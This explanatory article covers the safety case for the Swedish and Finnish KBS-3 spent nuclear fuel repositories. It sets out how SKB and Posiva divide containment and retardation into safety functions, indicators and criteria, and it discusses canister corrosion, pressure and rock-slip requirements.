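# Safety functions and safety function indicators in the KBS-3 nuclear waste repository

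## What is a KBS-3 repository, and what must its safety case show?

KBS-3 is a method, adopted by Sweden and Finland, for disposing of spent nuclear fuel deep in crystalline rock. Workers seal the fuel in copper canisters, place each canister in a hole about 400 to 500 metres below ground, surround it with compacted bentonite clay, and fill the tunnel above with more clay. KBS stands for *kärnbränslesäkerhet*, Swedish for nuclear fuel safety, and the 3 refers to the 1983 report that presented the design, the third in its series. After closure, the barriers must work without maintenance or any supply of energy or material.

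Nobody can test such a system over its working life, so Sweden and Finland require a safety case before they let anyone build or operate a repository. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. SKB, a company owned by Sweden's nuclear power plants, writes the Swedish safety case, and Posiva, owned by the power companies TVO and Fortum, writes the Finnish one. The regulators, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) and its Finnish counterpart (STUK), review the argument, and the national governments grant the licences.

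### Why the fuel needs isolation for so long

Spent fuel consists of uranium dioxide pellets in metal tubes, and is intensely radioactive after use in a reactor. SKB's *Long-term safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2011), the main report of the SR-Site assessment, compares its hazard with that of the ore it came from. Making one tonne of fuel takes about eight tonnes of natural uranium. After roughly 100,000 years, the spent fuel is about as toxic, if swallowed, as that uranium together with its natural decay products.

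That comparison gives a sense of scale, but it does not mean the fuel becomes harmless. The radiation a person would receive from standing near unshielded fuel falls greatly within a few thousand years. It then levels off because uranium-238 keeps producing radioactive decay products, so people would need shielding from the fuel practically forever.

The amount of spent fuel is small for an industrial waste. In 2011 SKB expected about 12,000 tonnes from the Swedish reactors then in the programme, enough to fill about 6,000 canisters.

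### The barriers, from the fuel outwards

The canister is about 4.8 metres long and 1.05 metres across, according to *The barriers in the KBS-3 repository in Forsmark* (Birgersson, 2015), a summary that SKB prepared for the environmental review of its application. Its outer shell is five centimetres of copper, which protects against corrosion. Inside, an insert of nodular cast iron, a strong form of cast iron, gives the canister its mechanical strength and has channels for the fuel assemblies. Each canister holds about two tonnes of fuel and weighs 25 tonnes (GPS Daily, *Swedish court grants permit to build nuclear waste burial site*).

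A buffer of bentonite clay surrounds the canister. The clay swells as it absorbs groundwater, closing the gaps left by installation. Once saturated, it lets almost no water flow through, so dissolved substances can cross it only by diffusion, the slow spreading of molecules through still water. This applies both to corrosive substances moving in and to radioactive ones moving out. A clay backfill occupies the tunnels above the deposition holes and makes it hard for anyone to get in.

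The last barrier is the rock. The Swedish site, Forsmark, lies on the coast north of Stockholm, in bedrock almost 1.9 billion years old. Open fractures are rare below about 300 metres, and at the repository depth of about 470 metres, water-carrying fractures are more than 100 metres apart on average. The deep groundwater contains no free oxygen, which helps protect the copper from corrosion, and it is salty enough at present to keep the clay from washing away. SKB also found no prospect of ore, so future generations have less reason to drill. The Finnish repository, Onkalo, is in rock of similar age at Olkiluoto on Finland's west coast, with tunnels at 400 to 450 metres.

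### Containment and retardation

SKB assigns these barriers two tasks. The primary one is containment, which means keeping all the radioactive material inside intact canisters. As long as the copper shell has no hole in it, no radioactive material gets out and nobody receives a dose. If a canister fails, the task becomes retardation, which means slowing the release and movement of radioactive material so that much of it decays on the way and the rest arrives in small amounts over time. The fuel also slows the release because it dissolves very slowly in repository conditions.

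KBS-3 relies on containment more heavily than many other repository designs do. France and Switzerland, for example, plan to use thick clay formations where water hardly flows. Radioactive substances would take a very long time to diffuse through that clay, so the steel container is needed mainly during the early, hot period. Fractures in granite may be few, but water moves along them, and a substance that reaches a well-connected fracture can travel much faster than it could through clay. Sweden and Finland therefore use a canister that should last for the whole assessment period, and the clay and rock around it serve mainly to keep conditions mild.

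### Licences and construction in December 2026

Finland is further along. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, and STUK started its review in May 2022. The ministry in charge first wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026. STUK gave its approval on 4 August 2026. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reported that STUK and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000. Later that month, workers began drilling the first deposition hole intended for use, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026).

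Posiva's *Historiallinen päätös* (2026) reports that the Finnish government granted the licence on 22 October 2026 and that it is the world's first for the disposal of spent fuel. It covers up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium, or about 3,300 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) puts the planned rate at no more than 60 canisters a year and the end of disposal in the 2120s.

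Posiva cannot start disposal until it has finished commissioning the plant, with tests that STUK must verify, and STUK has carried out a final inspection to confirm that the conditions for safe operation hold. Posiva gave no start date when it received the licence. Tu.no's *Snart klar* (2026) reported that in June TVO's chief executive, Philippe Bordarier, had hoped for a start at the end of 2026 or, more likely, in early 2027. Posiva must also submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years of the licence, so the case can still be revised after disposal has begun.

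Sweden is at least a decade behind. SKB applied in March 2011, and the government licensed the repository on 27 January 2022 in its decision *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet*. An environmental permit followed in October 2024. SKB broke ground on 15 January 2025, and the environmental permit became final in October 2025, after the Supreme Court let it stand.

So far the work has been above ground: clearing forest, preparing space for excavated rock, and building a water treatment plant and a bridge for the canisters. SKB is not allowed to start excavating until SSM approves its preliminary safety report. According to Östhammars kommun's *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026), a status report from the host municipality, SSM had not yet decided in late April 2026, though in February it had proposed conditions on rock investigations and on the use of certain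 materials.

Excavation should then take just over eight years, according to ANS's *Sweden’s SKB awards early contract for repository construction*. In *One of the world's first final repositories for spent nuclear fuel*, Vattenfall, one of SKB's owners, expects the first canisters to go underground at the end of the 2030s. The finished repository will have more than 60 kilometres of tunnels, as NEI Magazine's *Construction of Sweden's used fuel repository begins* notes, and SKB does not expect to complete them before the 2080s.

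### The limit on risk

SSM sets one risk limit for the repository as a whole. After closure, the annual risk of cancer or hereditary damage must not exceed one in a million for a representative person in the group at greatest risk. SKB converts this limit into a dose of about 0.014 millisievert a year (the sievert is the unit of radiation dose weighted for its effect on the body). That is around one percent of the dose a person in Sweden receives from natural background radiation.

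Together the two figures imply a chance of harm of about 7 percent per sievert. In outline, the risk in a given year *t* is then

R(t) ≈ 0.07 × [p₁D₁(t) + p₂D₂(t) + …]

where each *p* is the probability of one way in which the repository might develop and each *D* is the dose in sieverts that would follow from it in that year. To estimate the doses, SKB imagines, among other cases, a self-sufficient farm near the repository. Its fields have accumulated radioactive material from below, and the family drinks from a contaminated well and waters its crops from it.

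Finland limits the dose to the most exposed people to 0.1 millisievert a year over the first several thousand years. For later times, it limits the amounts of radioactive substances that may reach the environment each year.

The Swedish assessment covers a million years. SSM requires a detailed risk analysis for the first thousand years and a quantitative one up to about 100,000 years. Beyond that, SSM's guidance is that a strict comparison with the risk limit is no longer meaningful. For this later period, SKB must show that the barriers limit and delay releases as far as reasonably possible, with calculated risk as one piece of evidence among several.

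In SR-Site, the calculated risk stayed below the limit for the full million years, even with pessimistic assumptions about several uncertain factors. SKB's *Post-closure safety for the final repository for spent nuclear fuel at Forsmark* (2022, revised December 2025) is the main report of the newer assessment. When SKB (2023) introduced it, the company kept the main conclusion that a safe repository can be built at Forsmark.

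### Why the total is not enough

A repository can pass the risk test for very different reasons, because the test uses a sum of doses weighted by their probabilities. A failure that has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would give the farm 0.14 millisievert a year adds as much risk as a dose of 0.014 millisievert a year that is certain to occur. An engineer would want to treat these two problems differently but could not tell from the total which one the repository had.

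Some deliberately unrealistic calculations by SKB illustrate the difficulty. Each assumes that a barrier is missing from all 6,000 deposition holes from the first day. Birgersson reports the following results.

| What SKB assumes in every hole | Calculated dose |
|---|---|
| The buffer gives no protection, but the canisters start out sound | Moderate, because the copper itself resists corrosion for a long time |
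| Each canister has a hole 1 millimetre wide, and the buffer works | Nothing emerges for about 1,000 years. Some 10,000 years later the hole has widened, and the dose peaks at about 30 times the level that matches the Swedish limit. In the long run it is about 3 times that level |
| Each canister has a large hole, and the buffer works | Above the level that matches the limit, but below natural background |
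| Each canister has a large hole, and the buffer gives no protection | About 3 times natural background after some hundreds of years, falling in the long run to about 3 times the level that matches the limit |

With a hole in every canister, a working buffer and good rock do not bring the dose under the limit, which is why so much rests on containment. The value of the clay is harder to pin down. Judging by the case where only the buffer fails, a reviewer might decide that it hardly matters. But if the canisters already have large holes, the clay makes the difference between a dose below natural background and a peak three times above it, or roughly 300 times the level that matches the limit. How much one barrier contributes depends on the state of the others, and no single total can express that. (The table is also reassuring in its way: even the worst case exceeds background only for a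 limited time.)

In SR-Site, the risk that SKB expects comes from corrosion and earthquakes. Over tens to hundreds of thousands of years, very dilute groundwater, for instance from a melting ice sheet, might wash away enough clay to impair the buffer in about one percent of the deposition holes, or around 60 of them. Sulphide in the water could then reach the copper more easily and might corrode through one of the most exposed canisters within a million years. An earthquake could make the rock slip along a fracture that crosses a deposition hole. To reduce the corrosion risk, a designer might consider the copper thickness or avoid holes with high water flow. SKB limits the earthquake risk by keeping canisters at least 100 metres from the large fracture zones and rejecting holes that large fractures cross. The sum of the two risks can be compared with the limit, but a designer who wants to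 know where another centimetre of copper would help needs to see each risk separately.

Nobody can measure the dose at a farm 100,000 years from now. SKB and Posiva control only the initial state, which is the condition of each barrier when it has just been put in place, and the long-term analysis starts from there. An inspector can check that a copper shell is thick enough or that a hole contains enough clay only if someone has worked out beforehand how much is needed.

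## What are safety functions, indicators and criteria?

SKB works out those amounts by dividing containment and retardation into smaller jobs, called safety functions, each belonging to one part of the repository. Where it can, it then chooses a quantity to measure or calculate for each safety function, called a safety function indicator (indicator for short), and sets a limit for it, called a safety function indicator criterion (criterion for short).

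### One example: pressure on the canister

After closure, the swelling clay and the groundwater press on the canister, and the groundwater would press much harder if an ice sheet formed above the site. If the total pressure crushed the canister, radioactive material could get out. So the canister has to withstand isostatic load, which means pressure acting equally from all sides.

Withstanding that load is a safety function. In SR-Site, SKB defines a safety function in purely qualitative terms, as a role through which a part of the repository contributes to safety.

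An indicator is a measurable or calculable property that shows how far the part fulfils its function. For this function SKB uses the load, which is the swelling pressure of the clay plus the pressure of the groundwater. SKB can't measure the load under a future ice sheet, but can estimate it from the properties of the clay, the depth of the repository and the thickness of the ice.

A criterion is a numerical limit for the indicator, chosen so that the part fulfils its function as long as the indicator meets the limit. Here the limit is 45 megapascals (MPa), more than 400 times atmospheric pressure. SKB assumes that the clay contributes at most 15 MPa, which leaves 30 MPa for the water, roughly the pressure three kilometres down in the sea. Its engineers then showed by calculation that a canister of the chosen design can carry the total. In symbols:

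p(clay) + p(water) < 45 MPa ⇒ the canister withstands the load

If the load is below 45 MPa, the canister will hold, but a higher load does not necessarily mean that it will fail. In pressure tests, two canister mock-ups collapsed at around 130 MPa. A load of 50 MPa would miss the criterion but, judging by those tests, would probably leave the canister intact. SKB would have to go back to the strength calculations to find out. In its newer assessment, SKB rules out failure by isostatic load and calculates the consequences only as a hypothetical case, to illustrate how the other barriers would work.

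The criterion applies for the whole million years, whereas a design requirement applies when workers install the part. For example, the copper shell must be about five centimetres thick when installed, but the criterion requires only that some copper remain everywhere on the shell.

The functions of different parts depend on one another. In the pressure example, the clay's function is to limit its pressure on the canister, and the rock's is to provide stable mechanical conditions, including a limited water pressure. Every function that SKB gives to the clay or the rock either supports the canister or helps with retardation, and some, such as limiting the flow of water through the clay, do both.

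The top level of this structure consists of three ways SKB thinks a canister could fail: corrosion, isostatic load and shear load. Shear load is the force on a canister when rock slips along a fracture that crosses the hole it sits in.

### Why SKB chose the term "function indicator"

SKB avoided the terms "performance indicator" and "safety indicator" because nuclear waste specialists already used them, normally to refer to releases of radioactive substances or the resulting doses.

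The distinction matters in a repository that relies on containment, because the release and the dose would stay at zero while the copper thinned from five centimetres to one millimetre. An engineer who followed only the dose would see no change until a canister had failed, although copper thickness and clay density change long before that.

SKB has not always used its own terms consistently. Its 2008 analysis of SFR, the Swedish repository for low- and intermediate-level waste, has a chapter titled "Safety functions and safety performance indicators".

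### From choosing a site to assessing a million years

An early version of the scheme was a tool for choosing a site. *What requirements does the KBS-3 repository make on the host rock* (Andersson, Ström and colleagues, 2000) starts from two functions, isolation (SKB's word at the time for containment) and retardation, and identifies the rock properties that affect them. It separates requirements, which every site must meet, from preferences, which a site need not meet. Its indicators are rock properties that investigators could measure or estimate at a given stage of the search. A criterion is the indicator value used at that stage to judge whether the site met a requirement or a preference.

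Some of these criteria were much harsher than the ones SKB uses today. Failing any one of five was grounds for abandoning a site. One of the five required the groundwater at repository depth to contain less than 100 grams of dissolved salt per litre. Under the preferences, however, a good value for one property could offset a poor value for another, so Andersson and colleagues held that only an integrated safety assessment could settle whether a site was suitable.

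The criteria of 2000 applied to the rock as investigators found it. A safety assessment must also cover the canister and the clay, and follow all three as the climate changes. SKB did this in SR-Can, a preparatory assessment of the two candidate sites, Forsmark and Laxemar. The main report of 2006, *Long-term safety for KBS-3 repositories at Forsmark and Laxemar*, divided containment and retardation into 15 functions: three for the canister, seven for the buffer, one for the backfill and four for the rock.

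SKI and SSI, the two Swedish authorities that later merged into SSM, supported the use of safety functions and wanted SKB to extend it. Dverstorp and Strömberg (2008), in *SKI's and SSI's review of SKB's safety report SR-Can*, pointed out that the fuel had no safety functions. The fuel is by definition not a barrier, but the risk limit would be harder to meet if the fuel dissolved quickly. By SR-Site in 2011, SKB had 24 safety functions, three of them for the fuel.

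SKB also changed how it expressed the pressure criterion. SR-Can required the canister's resistance to be greater than the load, so an analyst had to work out both. SR-Site used a fixed limit of 45 MPa instead. In its response to the review, SKB explained that questions such as creep, the slow deformation of metal under load, belong in the canister's design analysis. The safety assessment takes the load that the design analysis has shown the canister can bear, and checks whether the load in the repository would ever exceed it.

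Between the two assessments, SKB altered five of the 16 numerical limits in SR-Can and dropped one. This suggests that more than a few criteria changed, although SKB told the authorities that few had.

- The largest acceptable rock slip across a deposition hole fell from 10 to 5 centimetres.
- The limit on chloride in the groundwater fell from 3 to 2 moles per litre.
- The lowest acceptable buffer temperature rose from −5 to −4 °C.
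- The lowest acceptable backfill temperature fell from 0 to −2 °C, the only clear relaxation among the five.
- The limit that guards against very dilute groundwater now counts all positive ions, where SR-Can counted only those with a double charge.
- A minimum swelling pressure meant to eliminate microbes disappeared. SKB now says only that a high clay density is favourable.

### What follows when criteria are met or missed

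SKB states that meeting all the criteria is neither necessary nor sufficient to argue that the repository is safe.

SR-Site shows why a repository can be safe without meeting every criterion. Dilute groundwater might impair the buffer in about 60 deposition holes, where the clay would then no longer meet its criteria. The calculated risk for the whole repository still stayed below the limit, because few, if any, of the canisters in those holes would corrode through.

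A missed criterion is therefore a reason for caution and further analysis. If the groundwater becomes too dilute, SKB has to calculate how much clay the buffer would lose, how that would change its swelling pressure and the flow of water through it, and how much faster the copper would then corrode. The resulting corrosion rate may still be acceptable.

Whether meeting the criteria is enough to keep the dose below the limit depends on which criteria are met. Meeting all the criteria for the clay, the backfill and the rock gives the canisters good surroundings but does not guarantee a dose below the limit, because a canister could still have failed for another reason, such as a faulty weld that the inspectors overlooked.

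The criteria for canister failure come closer to a guarantee. If no canister fails by corrosion, isostatic load or shear load, then no radionuclides escape, every dose *D* in the risk formula is zero, and so is the risk. SKB states explicitly that this conclusion holds provided that it has identified all the ways in which a canister can fail.

This condition also applies to the copper criterion, even though "copper thickness above zero everywhere" is almost a restatement of containment. SKB cannot measure the shell 100,000 years from now, so it has to calculate the thickness, and the calculation covers only the processes that SKB knows about and considers important. If it has missed one, the copper could be thinner than calculated, and the criterion could appear to be met when it is not.

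### Why many indicators have no limit

Most parts of a repository change gradually, often with no point at which acceptable performance turns into failure, whereas a pump works or does not, perhaps with a few states in between. Sulphide in the groundwater, a typical case, corrodes copper, so less is better. But the rate of corrosion also depends on how fast the water flows, how the fractures meet the deposition hole and whether the clay is intact, so a concentration that would be harmless in one hole could matter in another.

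For such indicators SKB writes "high", "low" or "limited" rather than a number. In its summary charts, 16 of the 24 entries for containment have a numerical criterion. A smaller share, 11 of 28, have one for retardation, because the release from a failed canister depends on many factors acting together. A few indicators have a rule of thumb instead. For example, SKB considers the rock's transport resistance, a measure of how strongly the fractures hold back dissolved substances, favourable above 10,000 years per metre. Andersson and colleagues had used the same figure as a preference in 2000.

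Where SKB does set a limit, it is usually to decide whether it can leave a harmful process out of the assessment. For instance, SKB can neglect the changes that heat causes in the clay minerals as long as the buffer stays below 100 °C. If the buffer gets hotter, SKB has to analyse those changes in detail.

### Margins differ from one criterion to the next

SKB had no systematic approach to margins when it set the criteria. It required only that, according to current scientific understanding, a part should fulfil its function whenever the criterion is met. Some parts could go much further beyond the limit than others before anything went wrong.

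The temperature limit has a large margin. Heat alters the clay minerals gradually, with no sharp threshold, and the hot period is geologically short, so SKB chose a temperature low enough to make the effect negligible. Dilute groundwater can wash the clay away, and this effect sets in more abruptly than that of heat. SKB could therefore set the limit closer to the point where erosion starts, with an experimental margin of about a factor of two. The limit on rock slip may have no margin, because a slip of five centimetres brings the canister to the calculated point of failure if the fracture crosses it at the worst place and angle and the clay is as dense as SKB allows.

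How far a value is from its limit is a poor guide to danger. Clay at 105 °C and a slip of 5.25 centimetres both exceed their limits by 5 percent. The clay would probably be fine, but the slip could break a canister in the worst position.

The authorities had noticed the lack of a system in SR-Can and asked for a more developed approach to margins. In SR-Site, SKB kept the criteria uneven but added an account of the margins, with a note on nearly every criterion. This is less satisfying than a common rule but probably more informative. A uniform safety factor of two, for example, would make little sense for both a temperature and a copper thickness of zero.

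### One property for several functions

Many properties of the clay depend on one another, so SKB has some freedom in choosing its indicators. One function of the buffer is to stop colloids, tiny particles that can carry radioactive substances, from passing through. The clay's small pores stop them, so pore size would be the more direct indicator. SKB uses density instead, because it determines the pore size for a given type of bentonite. SKB also needs to know the density anyway, since it affects microbes, the stiffness of the clay when rock slips, the swelling pressure and the flow of water.

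Density is a convenient substitute for pore size, but the link between them holds only for a particular clay. Changing the supplier could alter that link even if the density stayed the same. Dverstorp and Strömberg thought the substitution was acceptable if SKB identified and reported the property that matters most for long-term safety.

Dense clay filters colloids and limits microbial activity, but it also transmits more of the force to the canister when the rock slips and puts more swelling pressure on it. SKB therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit for the clay's density.

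### How SKB derived the functions

SKB built the list of safety functions from the two main functions and from decades of research on how a KBS-3 repository changes over time. It also keeps a catalogue of the known processes in each part of the repository. For SR-Site, it checked every long-term process in the canister and the buffer to see whether any needed its own safety function.

The catalogue has 15 processes for the canister. Seven already fell under existing functions. SKB judged six insignificant, including stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and a corrosive environment together crack metal. The remaining two were radiation shielding and heat conduction. Both are useful, but SKB made neither a function. An intact canister keeps shielding its surroundings without any further condition, while the radiation declines. The inside of the canister is hottest about ten years after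 deposition, too early for its ability to conduct heat to have changed.

According to SKB, none of the six insignificant processes would have led to a new function even if it had been significant. Salt deposits on the copper, for example, would have come under the existing function of providing a corrosion barrier. The functions are broad enough to cover most new threats, so the list's stability is only limited evidence that the analysis is complete. An error is more likely to be in the catalogue of processes, or in the judgement that one of them is negligible, than in the list of functions. SKB rechecked those judgements at the end of SR-Site, and it accepts that nobody can prove the set of functions complete.

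Dilution is the most conspicuous omission from SKB's safety functions. *Functional Requirements and Performance Assessment*, a paper on the disposal of spent fuel in clay, counts dispersion and dilution among the basic safety functions, along with confinement, slow release and limited accessibility. At a coastal site such as Forsmark, seawater could greatly reduce the calculated doses. SKB leaves dilution out because the repository's design cannot control it and the choice of site can do so only to some extent. Seabed around Forsmark will also become land as the shoreline moves, and radioactive material that has collected there can end up in soil where people grow food. SKB still includes dilution in its dose calculations, as it must when calculating doses from a well, but bases its case for meeting the risk limit on the less favourable conditions on land.

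SKB also considered a safety function for keeping people from drilling into the repository. It decided against one because the factors that discourage drilling, such as the repository's depth and the absence of ore, do not change over the assessment period. SKB addresses these factors when choosing the site and designing the repository, and analyses intrusion separately.

### Posiva's performance targets

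Posiva developed its own terms for the same kind of repository. In its 2012 safety case, TURVA-2012, it also gave each barrier safety functions. It called the conditions for fulfilling them "performance targets" for the canister, clay and other engineered parts, and "target properties" for the rock. A performance target is roughly what SKB calls a criterion.

The two companies use these limits somewhat differently. SKB presents its criteria mainly as aids to analysis. Posiva's targets are part of a hierarchy of requirements that runs from laws and regulations through safety functions and targets to design requirements and detailed specifications, so an engineer can trace a measurement on a finished part back to the safety function it serves. SKB also links its criteria to design requirements, but in SR-Site it stresses more than Posiva does that a repository can miss a criterion and still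 be safe.

Posiva's safety functions are also fewer and broader than SKB's. Posiva gives the canister a single function, a prolonged period of containment, while SKB gives it three for containment and two for retardation. Posiva assigns functions to the closure (the fill and seals in the access tunnels and shafts), which has none in SR-Site. It also gives the rock the function of isolating the fuel from people and the surface environment, which includes making intrusion less likely. SKB considered this kind of function and rejected it.

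A joint working group worked to align the two sets, and the companies published its conclusions in 2017 as *Safety functions, performance targets and technical design requirements for a KBS-3V repository*. The V stands for vertical, the orientation of the canisters in their holes. The group adopted Posiva's term, performance target, for the numerical limits.

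## What must the canister withstand?

The canister must withstand corrosion, isostatic load and shear load to contain the fuel. The iron insert bears both loads, and the copper around it must deform without tearing.

### Corrosion

The criterion for corrosion is that the copper thickness must be above zero everywhere on the shell. Once the oxygen trapped during construction has gone, the main threat is sulphide, a dissolved form of sulphur that occurs in deep groundwater and that some microbes produce. It turns copper into solid copper sulphide and releases hydrogen:

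2 Cu + HS⁻ + H⁺ → Cu₂S + H₂

Each sulphide ion uses up two copper atoms, so the damage depends on how much sulphide arrives. If the copper corrodes evenly, the depth lost is

d = 2 · M · J · t / ρ

where *J* is the amount of sulphide reaching each square metre of copper per year, in moles (the chemist's unit for counting molecules), and *t* is the time in years. *M* is the mass of a mole of copper, 0.0635 kilograms, and *ρ* is the density of copper, about 8,960 kilograms per cubic metre. One mole of sulphide per square metre removes about 0.014 millimetres. Removing the full five centimetres would take some 3,500 moles per square metre, which contain more than 100 kilograms of sulphur.

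Intact clay keeps *J* small because sulphide can cross it only by diffusion. The supply is then roughly

J = D · c / L

where *D* measures how easily sulphide diffuses through the clay, *c* is its concentration in the water at the outer edge, and *L* is the thickness of the clay, about 35 centimetres. Some round figures show the scale. Suppose that *c* is 0.01 moles per cubic metre (about 0.3 milligrams per litre) and *D* is 10⁻¹⁰ square metres per second, less than a tenth of its value in open water. About 0.00009 moles then reach each square metre in a year, or 90 moles in a million years, and the copper loses 1.3 millimetres. Allowing for the fact that the clay forms a ring around the canister raises this to about 1.7 millimetres.

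This example overstates the sulphide supply by assuming that fresh sulphide is always available all around the clay. In the rock, it would arrive mainly through a few fractures. But the example could underestimate corrosion if microbes made sulphide close to the copper, shortening its path, or if corrosion was concentrated in narrow pits, which could go deep with very little sulphide. *SSM's Evaluation of the Long-Term Safety of the Proposed Repository* (Strömberg and Dverstorp, 2014) reports that SKB rules out pitting because it would need oxygen or dissolved copper of a kind not expected in the repository, and that SKB sees a large margin against corrosion wherever the clay is intact. The margin shrinks if the clay has eroded and water flows directly past the copper. There was a separate dispute over whether copper also corrodes in pure, oxygen-free water.

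The shell need not be five centimetres thick everywhere when installed. SKB and Posiva's joint requirements of 2017 set a minimum of 40 millimetres. SKB has since accepted 35 millimetres on up to a tenth of the surface (Hedin, Alvestav and colleagues, 2025, *Post-closure safety evaluation of a carbon steel KBS-3 canister insert*). In the example above, the sulphide would have to be about 20 times as concentrated to corrode through 35 millimetres in a million years.

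A shell that is nearly corroded through still meets the criterion, but it may not withstand other loads. In their review, Strömberg and Dverstorp list the strength of a very thin remaining shell under high pressure as an open question.

### Pressure from all sides

Most of the pressure the canister must withstand would come from a future ice sheet. Without ice, groundwater and swelling clay together exert at most 14 MPa, according to Andersson, Erixon and colleagues (2005). SKB obtained SR-Site's criterion of 45 MPa by adding the clay's highest swelling pressure to the highest groundwater pressure. Strömberg and Dverstorp also report a more detailed SR-Site estimate of 44 MPa, which lists the weight of the ice separately. The 2017 requirement is 50 MPa, and Hedin and colleagues confirm that it still applied in 2025.

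| | Clay (MPa) | Groundwater (MPa) | Ice (MPa) | Total (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed estimate in SR-Site | 13 | 5 | 26 | 44 |
| SR-Site criterion | 15 | 30, including ice | – | 45 |
| Requirement since 2017 | 10 | 5 | 35 | 50 |

The detailed estimate assumes three kilometres of ice, while a pressure of 35 MPa corresponds to nearly four. The total load is higher even though the allowance for the clay has fallen from 15 to 10 MPa.

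In *Pressure tests of two KBS-3 canister mock-ups*, Nilsson, Lofaj and colleagues squeezed two shortened canisters in an industrial press in Germany to find out how much pressure a canister can withstand. SKB had reason to check because samples of the cast iron had stretched less than expected before breaking, and the results varied widely. Each mock-up was about a metre long and weighed five tonnes. For the first, the team used the part of a casting with the strongest signs of defects. Its fuel channels were also 12 millimetres off centre, which left only 22 millimetres of iron at the thinnest point.

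The team raised the pressure in steps, held each one for two minutes, and then took the mock-up out to measure the dents. At 40 MPa the copper had closed the two-millimetre gap between it and the iron. At 100 MPa the iron deformed permanently. At 130 MPa the first mock-up had a dent 20 millimetres deep but remained watertight, and the team stopped there to look for cracks. They found some about 10 millimetres deep, but none went through the wall. The cracks had probably started at casting defects, where the metal was being pulled apart, and stopped where it was being squeezed together.

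Only the second mock-up collapsed. It failed with a loud bang at 139 MPa, about 3.1 times the SR-Site criterion and 2.8 times the present requirement. The collapse left a dent almost 20 centimetres deep and large tears in the copper.

The margin looks smaller if failure includes local damage as well as collapse of the whole canister. In calculations cited by Nilsson and colleagues, local yielding begins at the corners of the fuel channels at 45 to 60 MPa. Strömberg and Dverstorp point out that SKB's design requirement concerned local collapse, for which the margin is much smaller than for collapse of the whole canister. A later calculation, reported by Hedin and colleagues, allowed for differences between cast iron inserts. No insert failed below 79 MPa, and all failed above 96 MPa. Some of the iron might therefore deform at slightly above 50 MPa, well below the load that would collapse a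 sound canister.

A two-minute press test cannot show how metal behaves under load for thousands of years, so SKB relies on separate studies of creep, the slow deformation of metal under sustained load. Reviewers for SSM asked whether anyone understood well enough why a little phosphorus lets copper creep further without breaking, and whether the effect would last.

### Rock slipping across the hole

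When a large fault moves in an earthquake, smaller fractures nearby may slip as well, including any that cross a deposition hole. The canister must be designed to withstand a slip of 5 centimetres at 1 metre per second, at any angle. SKB considers such a slip most likely when an ice sheet melts.

Pressure from all sides can be described by one number, but the force from a slip depends on where and at what angle the fracture crosses the canister, how far and how fast the rock moves, and how stiff the clay is. Speed matters because clay becomes stiffer when it deforms quickly.

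In SR-Site, SKB therefore set no separate numerical limit for the stress in the canister. Its engineers calculated what the chosen design could withstand and used the result to set limits on the surroundings, so that, as with the pressure criterion, an analyst has to check only the surroundings. The rock must not slip by more than 5 centimetres or faster than 1 metre per second, and the density of the saturated clay must stay below 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre. SKB used the same density limit to cap the clay's swelling pressure at 15 MPa.

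The 2017 requirements describe the clay by its strength instead of its density. A sample compressed slowly, without support from the sides, must fail at a pressure below 4 MPa. Strength is more closely related to the forces on the canister, since two clays of the same density can differ in stiffness.

A canister that meets these conditions is very likely to survive, but SKB does not put the chance of failure at zero. A 2014 calculation put a cast iron insert's chance of failure in a slip of exactly 5 centimetres at between about 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 450. The main danger is cracks growing at flaws in the iron. Strömberg and Dverstorp noted that flaws only a few millimetres in size probably matter, so the result depends on finding them before the insert goes into its shell. They also considered the canister's strength less certain if the slip occurs very near its top or bottom.

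### Testing a steel insert against the same requirements

SKB is considering replacing the cast iron in the insert with carbon steel, because it hopes to make steel inserts more reliably on an industrial scale. The steel insert is a thick tube with a framework of steel plates inside to hold the fuel. It has the same outer dimensions as the cast iron insert and fits into the same copper shell. Cast iron was still the reference design in May 2025.

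Most of the requirements concern what the canister must withstand, with little about how to build it, so Hedin and colleagues could apply them to a quite different insert. One of the few written for cast iron limits the insert's copper content to 0.05 percent, because radiation can cause copper atoms to cluster and the metal to become brittle. Hedin and colleagues applied that limit to the steel as well, although their calculations suggest that SKB could relax it.

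They tested two versions of the insert, one for fuel from boiling water reactors and one for fuel from pressurised water reactors, the two reactor types used in Sweden. The main mechanical results follow.

| Load | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MPa from all sides | Calculation and pressure test | Calculated collapse at just over 75 MPa, with 75 required. Metre-long test canisters did not collapse at 120 MPa |
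| Uneven pressure from the clay, without ice | Calculation | Collapse at 1.8 times the design load or more |
| Uneven pressure from the clay, with ice | Calculation | Collapse at 1.57 times the design load in the base case and 1.46 times in the pessimistic case, with 1.5 required |
| Slip of 5 centimetres at 1 metre per second | Calculation, with toughness tests on steel samples | Strain in the insert of about 1.4 percent at most, with 5 percent allowed |

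The first result is barely above the required safety factor of 1.5. But the calculation assumes the weakest steel that the standard permits, and it defines collapse as the point where the metal starts to deform much faster as the load rises. Because the calculated margin is smaller than for cast iron, the pressure test matters more. The dents were slightly shallower than the model predicted, which supports the calculation. The team stopped at 120 MPa to protect the press, so the steel version's collapse pressure is unknown.

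The safety factor of 1.46 is below the required value, although the canister would still carry the load. Hedin and colleagues accept it because the shortfall is small and the case combines the thickest ice, the highest swelling pressure and the most uneven swelling. That seems reasonable, but they made that judgement after seeing the result.

In the toughness tests, all the steel samples tore gradually rather than snapping. To calculate how large a crack the steel could tolerate, Hedin and colleagues assumed a toughness well below the measured values and reduced it by another 12 percent because hydrogen can make steel brittle. Hydrogen could form inside a sealed canister if leftover water corrodes the steel, so each canister is allowed to contain at most 600 grams of water. Under these assumptions, the tube could tolerate a crack about 12 millimetres deep when the rock slips, while the inspection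 standard accepts flaws only up to 4.4 millimetres. The lid could tolerate a crack about 3 millimetres deep under isostatic load.

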